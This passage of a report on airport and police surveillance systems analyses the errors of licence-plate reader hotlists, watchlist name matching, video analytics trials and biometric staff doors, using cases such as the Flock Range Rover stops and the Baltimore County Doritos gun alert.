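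About two weeks later, police in Nebraska stopped Tim Esterdahl, another motoring journalist. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* gives his plate as 34 08 DTM. He had read Feder's story and could explain the problem, but the stop still took about 90 minutes. Esterdahl (2026) recounts in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* that the officer couldn't find the VIN in the police database because the manufacturer had never sold or titled the vehicle. The missing record made the hotlist error harder to clear up. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before the stop, but nobody had fitted it.

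Flock's chief communications officer, Josh Thomas, apologised to Feder but said the system had found what police asked it to find. He attributed the stop to an incomplete entry and to officers who didn't compare the photograph with that entry. Feder suggested that alerts distinguish full matches from partial ones. Thomas called this fair feedback and said Flock had also spoken to the FBI about giving officers that information.

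Plymouth's police chief, Eric Fadden, acknowledged that his officers had missed the 10. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026) quotes him as saying the plate had been "improperly entered" in the national database. He defended how his officers made the stop, saying a stolen plate suggested a felony and a driver who might be armed or flee. The department learned more about New Jersey's plate formats after the stop. Fadden was preparing a report for the city council, which wanted to look again at the city's 18 cameras.

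Fadden also told Feder that an officer typing in the plate by hand could have made the same mistake. He is right, but that officer would first have had to notice the car. The plate readers checked every passing vehicle for 34 DTM, so police ended up tracking five cars in one state.

### A motorcycle in Montana

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped a woman and four children at gunpoint and made them lie face down on hot pavement. CBS News reports that an alert had matched their Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. In 2024, the city paid $1.9 million to settle the family's claim.

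In the Aurora error, unlike the Range Rover error, the police had the information they needed to reject the match. The listed plate belonged to a motorcycle from another state. A matching rule that compared either the state or the vehicle type would have prevented the alert. Vehicle type is the safer test, since software should rarely mistake a family car for a motorcycle.

### Rental cars reported as stolen

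False theft reports matter particularly to airports, because rental companies keep large fleets there and give the same car to a new driver every few days. In December 2022, Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims over its theft reports. Customers said that police had arrested or detained them over cars they had rented lawfully. Some blamed rental extensions that Hertz had failed to record or payments that hadn't gone through. Others said Hertz had rented them cars it had previously reported stolen.

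Hertz said that it reported 0.014% of its 25 million annual US rentals to the police, or about 3,500 a year. Many of these reports were presumably justified, but the minority that were false, or that stayed open after the car was returned, caused harm. If a rental car wrongly left on a hotlist went to a new customer every five days and passed an airport reader on each departure and return, it would raise 12 alerts in a month, involving six different customers.

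Airport police can catch many outdated hotlist entries for rental cars before a customer drives away. If a plate on the hotlist belongs to a car parked in the rental company's own lot, the entry is probably out of date. Each morning, the police could compare the hotlist with the cars ready for collection and ask the company to resolve any match before it rents the car out.

### How many wrongful stops begin with the list

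The Institute for Justice's catalogue of wrongful stops has grown from 27 cases to 36. Its one-line descriptions can be used to roughly separate misreads from bad hotlist entries. The Institute attributes the Range Rover and Aurora stops to misreads, but other accounts show that the plate readers read the characters correctly. The table therefore counts the two Range Rover cases as bad entries and puts Aurora in the last row.

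| Apparent cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The reader misread the plate | 8 |
| The list entry was wrong or out of date | 11 |
| Police misinterpreted an alert or record, or linked it to the wrong car or person | 13 |
| Other or unclear | 4 |

Two of the 11 bad entries were for rental cars that police had recovered but not taken off the list, one in Hercules, California, in 2018 and the other in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022. Three were for Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly after officers put their plates on a hotlist by mistake.

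Correcting the list would not have prevented most of the 13 cases of misinterpretation. Blaze Media (2026) describes one in Florida, where a camera correctly recorded Lindsey Isaacs' black Dodge Durango three miles from a fatal crash. Investigators had found maroon paint on one of the vehicles hit, but Isaacs still spent 13 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Police later arrested the driver of a maroon Durango.

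The catalogue can't show how common each cause is, because it includes only cases that reached the press or the courts. A bad entry can lead police to stop the same driver several times, so it is more likely to be reported than a single misread. The catalogue also leaves out readers mounted on police cars. The Institute's separate database, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), lists 279 incidents but is less useful here because most involve officers who misused the data, for example to follow former partners.

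Police forces could provide better evidence by recording the outcome of every alert. The Institute found only one place that regularly publishes such errors, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the traffic stops prompted by a Flock alert. One suburb can't represent the country, but Oak Park's figure gives errors as a share of stops, while the catalogue has no total to compare its errors against.

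### Matching passenger names

Airlines send the TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex before a flight, usually starting 72 hours ahead. The TSA's Secure Flight programme compares these details with the No Fly List of people who may not board and the Selectee List of people who receive extra screening. Both lists come from the government's consolidated terrorist watchlist, which an FBI-run centre maintains.

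An exact comparison of names would miss people, because one Arabic or Russian name can have many spellings in the Latin alphabet. The software therefore accepts near matches, and an analyst reviews the possible matches. If the analyst can't rule a passenger out, the airline withholds the boarding pass until the passenger shows an identity document.

Before the TSA took over watchlist matching from the airlines, a process it completed in 2010, many of the errors came from matching passengers by name alone. In 2004, airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because his name resembled one on a list. He needed several weeks and help from senior officials to clear up the mistake.

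Matching birth dates as well as names can greatly reduce false matches. Suppose the example airport's lists hold 10,000 people, and each entry loosely matches the name of one traveller in a million. The 100,000 daily travellers would then produce 1,000 false name matches a day. Most adults' birth dates fall within a span of about 20,000 days, so also requiring the same birth date would reduce the total to about one false match every 20 days.

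That gain depends on complete entries. If 5% of the entries had no birth date, those 500 entries alone would still produce 50 false matches a day. As with 34 DTM, a small number of vague entries can cause nearly all the errors. Birth dates are also less distinctive for some groups than the calculation assumes. Many refugees' documents give 1 January as their birthday because officials didn't know the real date.

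### What auditors found in the watchlist

The Justice Department's Inspector General tested 105 watchlist records in 2007 and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them, even though they had already been through quality checks. Some errors would lead officials to stop the wrong person, and others could make a real suspect harder to recognise.

A second audit by the same office, in 2009, examined how the FBI added people to the list and removed them. In 15% of the terrorism investigations it reviewed, the FBI had failed to nominate at least one subject. When agents closed a case and should have removed someone, they were late 72% of the time, and in 8% of cases they hadn't removed the person at all. These audits show that a watchlist can omit people who should be on it while keeping people who should have been removed. They are old, however, and the government has since changed its procedures,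 so their percentages shouldn't be applied to today's list.

Omitting someone from a watchlist can let an attacker board a plane. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to bomb a flight to Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria the month before, but officials never put Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. The State Department also believed at first that he had no US visa, because of a misspelling of his name. A better matching algorithm at the airport couldn't have flagged him because he wasn't on the list.

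### How a traveller seeks correction

A traveller who is repeatedly delayed or refused can apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which opened in 2007. The applicant describes the problem online and supplies identity documents. DHS staff then check whether the traveller has been confused with someone else. If the traveller is on the watchlist, the FBI's centre reviews the entry with the agency that proposed it.

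DHS has said that about 98% of applicants for redress have no connection to the watchlist. They receive a redress number to enter when they book, which lets Secure Flight tell them apart from the listed person. The number works at every US airport because one agency does the matching. It can't help if the traveller forgets to enter it or the airline fails to pass it on. It also doesn't improve the vague watchlist entry that caused the confusion, so the next traveller with a similar name has to apply too.

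Redress has been much weaker for people on the list. DHS long refused to confirm or deny anyone's status. After a federal court in Oregon found the process unconstitutional in 2014, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the No Fly List. Those on the list can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and reply to it, but the summary may leave out the evidence they most need to see. The change did not extend to people on the Selectee List or to most foreign visitors.

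The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, shows why secrecy makes errors last. In 2004, an FBI agent misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. When she sought redress, the government replied without telling her whether she had been listed. The mistake became public only after a trial. The government had taken her off the No Fly List years earlier, but the error had spread to other records, and in 2014 the judge ordered the government to trace and correct it in all its databases.

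### Why one bad entry keeps causing stops

A wrong hotlist entry produces the same result at every camera that reads the plate, whereas a misread may not recur because it depends on the camera, the light and the plate. Flock's network has more than 120,000 cameras, according to figures Senator Josh Hawley cited when he opened an investigation of the company in August 2026.

Police who discover an error can suppress further alerts for that plate, but only for their own force. Langley, Flock's chief executive, told The Drive that the company doesn't want to make that decision for other cities. A driver who crosses ten police areas could therefore be stopped ten times, even if each force suppresses the plate after its first stop. Flock could add a note to later alerts saying that another force had checked the car and found the entry wrong, which would still leave the decision to each force.

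Langley blames NCIC's old design and proposes letting any police force dispute an entry. If the force that made the entry didn't defend it within perhaps a day or a week, the system would delete it. He also wants entries to expire after 7 or 30 days unless an investigator renews them, as Flock already requires for lists that forces create in its system.

Feder wants the database to reject incomplete plates. This is difficult because Fadden counts more than 8,000 plate formats in the United States, and 34DTM could be a valid personalised plate. The entry form would need to ask for the issuing state and plate type, and could then require all seven characters for a New Jersey manufacturer plate. Police would still need to be able to enter partial plates, flagged as incomplete.

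The two Range Rover stops give a simple test of these proposals:

| Fix | Minnesota, 28 June | Nebraska, mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Required plate type and length | would have caught the error | would have caught the error |
| "Incomplete" flag set by the person making the entry | no help if they thought it complete | no help if they thought it complete |
| Alert that highlights extra characters on the plate | probably enough | probably enough |
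| Expiry after 7 days | too late | prevented, unless renewed |
| Expiry after 30 days | too late | too late |
| Correction sent to every copy after the first stop | too late | prevented |

Required fields and highlighted differences work best because they take effect before anyone is stopped. Expiry dates are more useful against outdated entries, such as those for rental cars that have been recovered, but a busy police force may forget to renew the entry for a car that is still missing. NCIC already deletes old records, though a stolen vehicle's entry can remain for several years.

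Automatically deleting an entry after an unanswered dispute carries the same risk, because a police force that is slow to respond would lose correct entries along with incorrect ones. A safer rule would keep the entry but mark it as disputed, so that an alert would still prompt a second look but would no longer justify a stop by itself.

Airport police can measure how quickly NCIC corrections reach them, even though they can't redesign the system. They could ask a neighbouring force to list a test plate, cancel it, and drive a car with that plate past the airport's reader every hour until the alerts stop.

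## Video analytics for intrusions, abandoned objects and weapons

Video analytics software monitors camera feeds for events. Unlike plate readers and face matchers, it doesn't search for entries on a list, so someone has to define in advance what counts as an intrusion or an abandoned bag. Many of its errors arise because that definition doesn't fit what happens in front of the camera.

Much of the best public evidence comes from France, where police and transport operators tested video analytics software at large events around the 2024 Paris Olympics. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers metro and railway stations, venues and streets, but no airports.

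### From camera to alert

The software first runs a detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, on several frames a second. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as person, bag or car, and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes in successive frames into a path, using position, speed and appearance. Following someone from one camera to the next is harder, because the views may not overlap and the same coat can look different in another light.

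Rules then turn these paths into events. During calibration, staff draw zones on each camera's picture and set limits. An intrusion rule raises an alert when a person's box enters a forbidden zone, a direction rule when a path runs the wrong way, and an abandoned-object rule when nobody has been near a bag for a set time, such as a minute. Some products replace the rule with a learned anomaly score, which measures how unusual a scene looks. Weapon detection hardly needs a rule, since a box labeled "gun" is enough to raise an alert.

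In the French systems, alerts gave only the camera, the time and the type of event. They didn't mark the object on the image, so operators sometimes struggled to find what had triggered the alert. The metro operator RATP would have liked a marker, but the national railway, SNCF, preferred not to have one so that the software wouldn't influence its staff.

### How each step fails

Detection depends on how many pixels an object covers. If a camera 1,920 pixels wide views a scene 20 metres across, a 20-centimetre handgun spans about 19 pixels. In a scene 40 metres across, it spans fewer than ten. At the 2024 Cannes film festival, weapon-detection software raised gun alerts for outstretched arms and for people scratching their noses, and missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. The city then chose lower cameras and improved the settings. By the Christmas market, the software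 recognised soldiers' weapons but still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns. Across all events, Cannes officers went out to check only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

Lighting can cause video analytics to detect objects that aren't there. The French software mistook puddles, shadows and reflections for abandoned bags, and it mistook illuminated signs and low sun on fountains for fires. Operators had calibrated their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some off temporarily when storms came at the start of the Olympics.

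Crowding disrupts tracking, causing both false alarms and missed detections of abandoned bags. If the owner sits down, stands behind the luggage or wears clothes the colour of the floor, the detector may lose them, and the software treats the bag as abandoned. If the owner walks away but a stranger stops beside the bag, the software treats the stranger as the owner because it doesn't recognise individuals. The Comité d’évaluation found that detection mostly worked when the area around a bag was empty, which is rare in both railway stations and departure halls.

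Intrusion zones can give wrong results because staff draw them on a flat image. A passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the track because their head and shoulders overlap it in the image. Checking only the bottom of the person's bounding box, where the feet should be, helps unless other people hide the feet. If someone knocks or zooms the camera, the scene shifts but the zone stays in the same place on the screen. Cannes has 997 cameras, but most can turn, and the city used only 17 that were fixed or could be locked in position.

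The software also can't determine why a person is somewhere. Maintenance workers trigger intrusion alerts, and a group walking briskly in one direction can look like a crowd fleeing. The evaluation calls an alert about an authorised worker an operational false positive, because the software worked as configured, and calls an alert caused by a software error a technical one. If operational false positives are counted as correct detections, a gun detector that flags every armed police patrol in a terminal could have perfect precision and be nearly useless, so airports should decide how to count them before comparing suppliers.

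### False alerts per camera per day

False alerts from face and plate recognition can be counted per person or vehicle that passes, but continuous video has no such natural unit. Software that checks each camera once a second and raises a false alert once in 100,000 checks could be described as 99.999% accurate. It would still produce nearly one false alert per camera per day, or 864 a day in a control room with 1,000 cameras.

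The number of false alerts per camera per day is more useful, because a manager can multiply it by the number of cameras and the time each check takes. Alert rates differed widely between two of the French trials. During the Olympics, RATP analysed video from up to 300 cameras at a time for 20 days and counted 2,085 alerts, 516 of them false. At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days. The table applies those rates to 1,000 cameras and allows one minute per alert.

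| Rate | Per camera per day | 1,000 cameras, per day | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris metro, false alerts | 0.09 | 86 | 1.4 hours |
| Paris metro, all alerts | 0.35 | 348 | 5.8 hours |
| Cannes festival, all alerts | 168 | about 168,000 | about 2,800 hours |

One operator at a time could handle the metro's rate, while the Cannes rate would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. At the festival, a single officer per shift received an alert every 30 seconds on average. The officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, none of which required anyone to go and look. Some of the Cannes alerts were correct detections of people crossing lines, so the false alert rate was lower than 168.

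The metro's false-alert rate may be slightly too favourable. RATP analysed only about 250 cameras on some days, and if it had analysed that number every day, the rate would be 103 false alerts a day per 1,000 cameras. Its crowd-movement settings were also so strict that they produced no alerts.

A daily average does not show bursts of false alerts. If rain makes 50 of the 1,000 cameras each raise a false alert every ten minutes, the control room gets 300 extra alerts an hour, when staff may already be busy with the weather's other effects. Airports should therefore ask suppliers for the false alert rate in the worst hour as well as the daily average.

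### Tests on video from Gatwick Airport

From 2008, NIST ran an early public test of this kind of software on airport video, as a surveillance task within TRECVID, its yearly evaluation of video analysis. The UK Home Office had recorded about 100 hours of video with five cameras at London Gatwick, covering a lift, a controlled door and busy public areas. The software had to find events such as a person running, putting down an object or moving against the flow. According to *TRECVID 2011* (2011), NIST scored the results against events that the Linguistic Data Consortium had marked by hand.

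Rose, Fiscus and colleagues (2008), in *TRECVid Event Detection*, set out the protocol. For each event, a system reported a start and end time, a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision. The evaluators plotted misses against false alerts across the range of possible thresholds. They didn't know what real users would need, so they chose a surrogate application with fixed costs, which gave a single score:

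$$\text{score} = P_{\text{miss}} + 0.005\,R_{\text{FA}}$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of events missed and $R_{\text{FA}}$ is the number of false alerts per hour of video. Lower scores are better, and a system that never raises an alert scores 1. In the early years, many entries scored near or above 1.

A system with a good score on this scale could still be unworkable in a control room. One that caught half the events and raised 50 false alerts an hour would score 0.75, comfortably better than the score for raising no alerts. But the system would also produce 1,200 false alerts per camera per day, seven times the total alert rate that overwhelmed the officers at Cannes. The scale's weights assumed about 20 events an hour, and real intrusions or abandoned bombs are far rarer.

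The results still became a reference point for border security. Macrini, Gorodnichy and Laganiere (2014), in *Video analytics evaluation*, used them in a survey of ways to assess how well systems track people to detect loitering and tailgating (following someone through a secure door). NIST (2019) later described a successor programme, in which one test included 37 activities. The programme's recordings are long and nothing may happen in them for extended periods, which makes them more like footage of an airport perimeter at night. The Gatwick scores are too old to describe current products, but they show why a buyer should ask how a benchmark weighs false alerts.

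### What the French experiment found

Between April and December 2024, the French operators tested the software at 33 events and some 70 sites, with at most about 800 cameras. Nearly all of them used a product from Wintics, while Cannes used one from Videtics. The software didn't learn from the footage during the trial, so it improved mainly because staff got better at choosing cameras and settings.

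| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
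| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The software did best when it only had to detect a person in a zone. Abandoned objects were much harder, because the software had to recognise the bag, find its owner and judge whether the object belonged there. In SNCF's Olympic results, 168 of 270 abandoned-object alerts were false, including 94 for station furniture and 35 for puddles, reflections or similar things. Another 81 correctly detected objects that turned out to be buckets and other cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant. Before the operational phase, the Paris police gave up on detecting people who had fallen, because the software confused them with any object of similar size.

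About 75% of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts were technically correct, but RATP considered only 14 (0.7%) operationally relevant. At similar rates, a control room with 1,000 cameras would get about 350 alerts a day, of which two or three would be worth pursuing. Across the whole trial, SNCF recorded seven interventions and the Paris police one, while RATP sent teams out a few times.

The software's usefulness was unusually hard to show at the Olympics because so many police officers were already there. It did better at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large closed area across the river from the rowing venue and patrols could respond quickly. RATP also halved its response time after an alert. This suggests that airports should start with a long perimeter fence or a closed service area before trying the software in a crowded check-in hall.

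The trial produced little evidence about missed events. Counting them would have required people to watch the same footage or stage intrusions and abandoned bags, and the operators rarely did either. SNCF checked its incident reports and found nothing that the software should have caught. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in the closed area. The police confirmed that no others had entered that day, but only after the Comité d'évaluation asked them to check. The false alert rates in the table could therefore come partly from settings that also missed real events.

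### What became of the experiment

The evaluation left the decision about the system's future to politicians. A 2025 French Senate report called the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Parliament extended the experiment from March 2025 to the end of 2027, and the government then asked to extend it to 2030, partly to cover the Winter Games in the Alps.

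Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie's objection that the software failed on crowd movements and gave uneven results on abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it merely helps operators who face many screens. Her criticism is close to the official findings. His defence is reasonable for intrusions but hard to reconcile with how few alerts led to action.

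A law of 18 August 2026 extended the experiment to the end of 2030 and opened it to buildings and other public places that are particularly exposed to threats, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, acknowledges in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the law. But the Council limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to a renewable period of three months. In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior ministry's list of buildings, so it was unclear whether airport terminals would be included.

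French cities can't install video analytics software on their own authority. Clubic's *Le Conseil d'État vient de tracer une ligne rouge* (2026) reports that in January France's highest administrative court ruled against Nice, whose software alerted police to cars parked illegally outside schools. The court held that a law permitting cameras doesn't permit automated analysis of their footage.

### Learned anomaly scores and vision-language models

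Rule-based systems can detect only events that someone specified in advance. Learned anomaly detection is meant to avoid this limit. One common design trains a model on ordinary footage to predict the next frame, then assigns higher anomaly scores to frames it predicts poorly. Another trains a model on recordings labelled only as containing or not containing an incident, and the model learns which parts to score highly.

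But most rare events are harmless. A passenger sprinting to a gate or a school choir singing in arrivals may get a higher anomaly score than a thief who walks off calmly with someone else's suitcase. Normal activity also changes. A new shop or a holiday crowd can raise scores across a terminal until the operator retrains the model, and retraining on recent footage can result in low scores for a problem that happens every day.

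Benchmark scores have improved. In 2018, Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah released 1,900 surveillance videos that have become a standard test, and their method scored about 75%. In 2025, Muchao Ye and colleagues reported about 87% on the same test with a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words. These percentages are roughly the chance that a method gives a frame from an incident a higher score than an ordinary frame. They don't include an alert threshold, so they can't be converted into false alerts per camera per day. If an operator chose a threshold that 1% of ordinary one-minute clips exceeded, each camera would raise about 14 false alerts a day, and 1,000 cameras would raise 14,400.

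The Comité d'évaluation expected that tools combining language and vision-language models would perform very well but be difficult to regulate. It also noted that the contract's technical limits, including a ban on software that keeps learning while in use, may have discouraged suppliers with more sophisticated products. The French results may therefore understate what newer software can do.

An airport could sensibly use a vision-language model to check alerts from a simpler system. If the model rejected 90% of RATP's false abandoned-object alerts and 5% of the correct ones, the share of alerts that were false would fall from 78% to about 27%. These rejection rates are hypothetical, and real ones would be worse if the second model misjudged the same dark or blurred pictures as the first. An airport could measure them on alerts it has already saved and reviewed.

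### What airports and suppliers claim

In June 2024, the Airport Cooperative Research Program (ACRP) advised airports to be cautious about which systems they combine with AI until a product is well trialled. ACRP's *Enhancing Airport Security* (2024), published the same day, is more enthusiastic. It says that Punta Gorda Airport in Florida uses AI to spot tailgating at secure entrances, and that this has "significantly improved" the airport's accuracy in identifying incidents and reduced the need for round-the-clock staffing.

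The article gives no figures for either claim, and its only reference for them is a web page of the supplier, Hakimo. The staffing claim is plausible, since a small airport can't have someone watch every door all night. To test the accuracy claim, the airport would have to count how many staged tailgating attempts its staff caught before and after installing the software, and how many false alerts the software added.

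ACRP also says that video analytics systems "learn over time", but the French systems were designed not to. An airport should therefore ask whether its supplier retrains the software and who tests each new version.

In Grant's *How AI can boost airport security*, a 2023 trade feature, Dallas-Fort Worth's head of operations similarly says that new technology in the exit lanes between the airport's secure and public areas has improved security, again without figures. Exit lanes suit this software because nearly everyone should be walking in the same direction, and none of the 21 wrong-direction alerts in the French trial was false. This makes the claim believable, but doesn't show how much security improved at Dallas-Fort Worth.

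### A gun alert at a school in Baltimore County

The clearest case of a false video alert leading to harm happened at a school, not an airport. On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched him. He was 16 and had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice, according to The Banner, a local news outlet.

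Human reviewers had already rejected the alert. According to a joint statement from the school system and the police, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, the software sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, no further action should have followed.

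But the software had also sent the alert to school staff for their information. The district acknowledged in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* that the principal didn't know about the cancellation. At 7:17, she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, 17 minutes after three people had rejected the alert.

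Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that the student told CNN's affiliate officers made him kneel and put his hands behind his back. The police defended their response, although WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers doubting the alert.

Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it. The student, who says police showed him the picture, told The Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the picture, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the mistake was. The student is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The school system replied that alerts are based on objects, not individuals. That describes the design, but only a test would show whether the detector makes more mistakes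 when people with darker skin are holding the object.

Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. This is defensible if the technology's job is to send doubtful images to reviewers, and the reviewers did their job within two minutes. The failure was sending the unreviewed alert to people who had no part in the review but could call the police. An airport would create the same risk if its software sent every gun alert to terminal managers and airlines as well as to the control room.

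The district promised annual reminders about its procedures and told principals to contact its safety director with any concerns. These measures rely on people remembering the procedure when they think someone has a gun. Withholding alerts from everyone else until the reviewers had decided would be more dependable. In this case, that would have delayed a warning about a real gun by at most two minutes. If that delay is too long, the cancellation could replace the original alert on every screen, and police dispatchers could check the alert's current status with the reviewers before sending armed officers.

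## Staff doors and automated gates: impostors, tailgating and outages

When the software at a biometric staff door finds a match and the worker's record allows entry, the lock opens within seconds and nobody compares the images. A wrongful entry looks the same in the log as an ordinary one.

### From vetting to the lock

A worker's access starts with a background check. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the airport operator to check two identity documents, take the worker's fingerprints under direct observation and submit them for a search of FBI criminal records. The operator cannot grant unescorted access if the search shows a disqualifying conviction in the past ten years. The TSA also carries out a security threat assessment.

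Canada stores biometric templates on airport workers' identity cards. The *Canadian Aviation Security Regulations, 2012* require a security clearance before an airport operator issues a card. The operator photographs the worker's face and captures fingerprint and iris images. It then sends templates made from the fingerprints and irises to CATSA, the national air transport security authority, which checks their quality and whether the person already has an active card. The second check can expose someone who has applied under two names. After issuing the card, the operator must destroy the images and any template that isn't stored on the card.

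At the door, the software compares the worker's biometric scan 1:1 with the template for their badge. If the two match, the system checks whether the worker may use that door at that time. The controller releases the lock only after this permission check. According to Wings Magazine, Canadian airports set these permissions by area, hour and day. CATSA leaves the final decision on access to the airport authority.

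| Question at the door | What answers it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the enrolled person? | The biometric match | The sensor accepts a mask |
| Is that person still authorised? | An up-to-date permission record | Nobody cancelled a dismissed worker's badge |
| Did only one person pass? | A turnstile, a sensor or a guard | A stranger follows a worker through |

Even a perfect biometric match confirms only that someone is the person on the badge. A door that relied on the match alone would admit a dismissed worker every time.

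Suppliers sometimes blur this distinction. AviationPros' *Biometrics Can Close a Key Vulnerability in Airport Security* (2025), by the chief executive of a company that sells face authentication, lists lost badges, borrowed badges and late deactivation as weaknesses that biometrics can address. Face matching would stop most people from using a lost or borrowed badge, but it would not fix late deactivation. The article acknowledges that sensitive areas usually have some biometric check already, so much of the benefit would be at office doors.

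### Late revocation and wrong records

US rules require a door to refuse a worker immediately once the airport withdraws their authority, but that doesn't help if the airport hasn't heard that the worker has left. Suppose the example airport has 20,000 badge holders and 4,000 leave their jobs each year, about 11 a day. If cancelling a badge takes three days on average, about 33 former workers have a working badge at any time, rising to about 330 if it takes 30 days.

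An audit that the DHS Inspector General published on 4 November 2026 found failures earlier in the process. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that airport operators issued badges before the TSA had finished its security threat assessments. One worker received a badge on 27 November 2023. The TSA sent a "Do Not Issue" notice 16 days later, but the airport didn't revoke the badge. The TSA later found that the worker hadn't sufficiently documented a right to work in the United States and revoked the badge on 24 May 2024, more than five months after the notice.

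TSA failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). Some operators' violations lasted as long as 1,082 days.

The auditors also compared 457 worker records from five airports with the TSA's own data and found inconsistencies in identities, badges and access levels. In one case, the airport had recorded a request for access to a restricted area, but the TSA's system showed a request for a public area only. If a clerk enters the wrong identity details, the TSA may vet a different person, and the biometric lock will then correctly recognise a worker whom nobody has properly checked.

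Background checks also become outdated. The FBI's Rap Back service keeps workers' fingerprints and notifies subscribers of new criminal records. Since March 2022, the TSA has required airports to enrol workers with unescorted access. Auditors sampled 451 workers who should have been enrolled and found that some were not. For another 51, about 11%, they couldn't tell because the airports no longer had the records.

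The public version of the audit redacts the number of mismatched records and the number of workers missing from Rap Back, so readers can't tell how common these failures are. They aren't new. In 2015, HSToday reported that the same office had found thousands of incomplete or inaccurate worker records, and 73 airport workers with links to terrorism whom the TSA had failed to flag.

US airports must audit their badges at least once a year, so someone whose employer doesn't report that they have left could keep a working badge for many months. A better safeguard would be to make employers confirm their list of badge holders every month and to suspend the badge of anyone they leave out. Some workers would be locked out because their employer forgot to reply, but the badge office could correct that the same day.

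### Tailgating

When one authorised worker opens a door and two people walk through, the system logs one entry. If this happened once in every 1,000 entries, and staff at the example airport made 20,000 entries a day, 20 people would enter unchecked each day, however accurate the face matcher was.

Airports rely partly on rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids people to enter a secured area without following its access procedures or to let others use their badges. At Toronto's island airport, PortsToronto (2025) makes pass holders promise not to lend their pass, disclose their PIN or use the pass to let unauthorised people in. But a worker who is pushing a trolley with both hands, or who thinks it rude to shut a door on a colleague, may not check who is behind them.

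US airports must also run a challenge programme, which requires staff to question or report anyone in a secured area who isn't displaying a badge. This can catch a tailgater who got through the door undetected. It works less well if the intruder is wearing a lost badge, because few people will compare the small photograph with the wearer's face.

Physical barriers prevent tailgating more dependably than cameras. A full-height turnstile admits one person at a time, and a pair of interlocked doors holds each worker in a small space until a sensor confirms that nobody else is there. Both are slow, and neither suits a doorway used for catering trolleys or wheelchairs. Cameras can flag a second person at an ordinary door, but a guard then has to arrive before the intruder disappears.

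In 2019, the DHS Inspector General reported that covert tests had found vulnerabilities at staff access points, but published no success rates. An airport can measure its own rate by sending testers without badges to follow staff through doors, then counting how many get in and how many of those are later challenged.

### False faces and blended photographs

An impostor can try to fool the sensor with a printed photograph, a video on a screen, a mask or an artificial fingerprint. Standards bodies call this a presentation attack. Detection software checks for signs that the sensor is not viewing a live person, such as a lack of depth, an unusual reflection or the texture of paper. Some devices add infrared cameras. A guard beside the gate also helps, because a person may notice a mask that fools the camera.

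Software can blend two people's faces into one photograph, called a morph, that resembles both closely enough to match either of them. If one of them obtains a passport with that photograph, the other may be able to travel on it. The passport is genuine, so its security features pass inspection, and the traveller shows the gate a real, live face. In 2018, the Peng! Collective, a German activist group, said it had obtained a German passport with a photograph that blended a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

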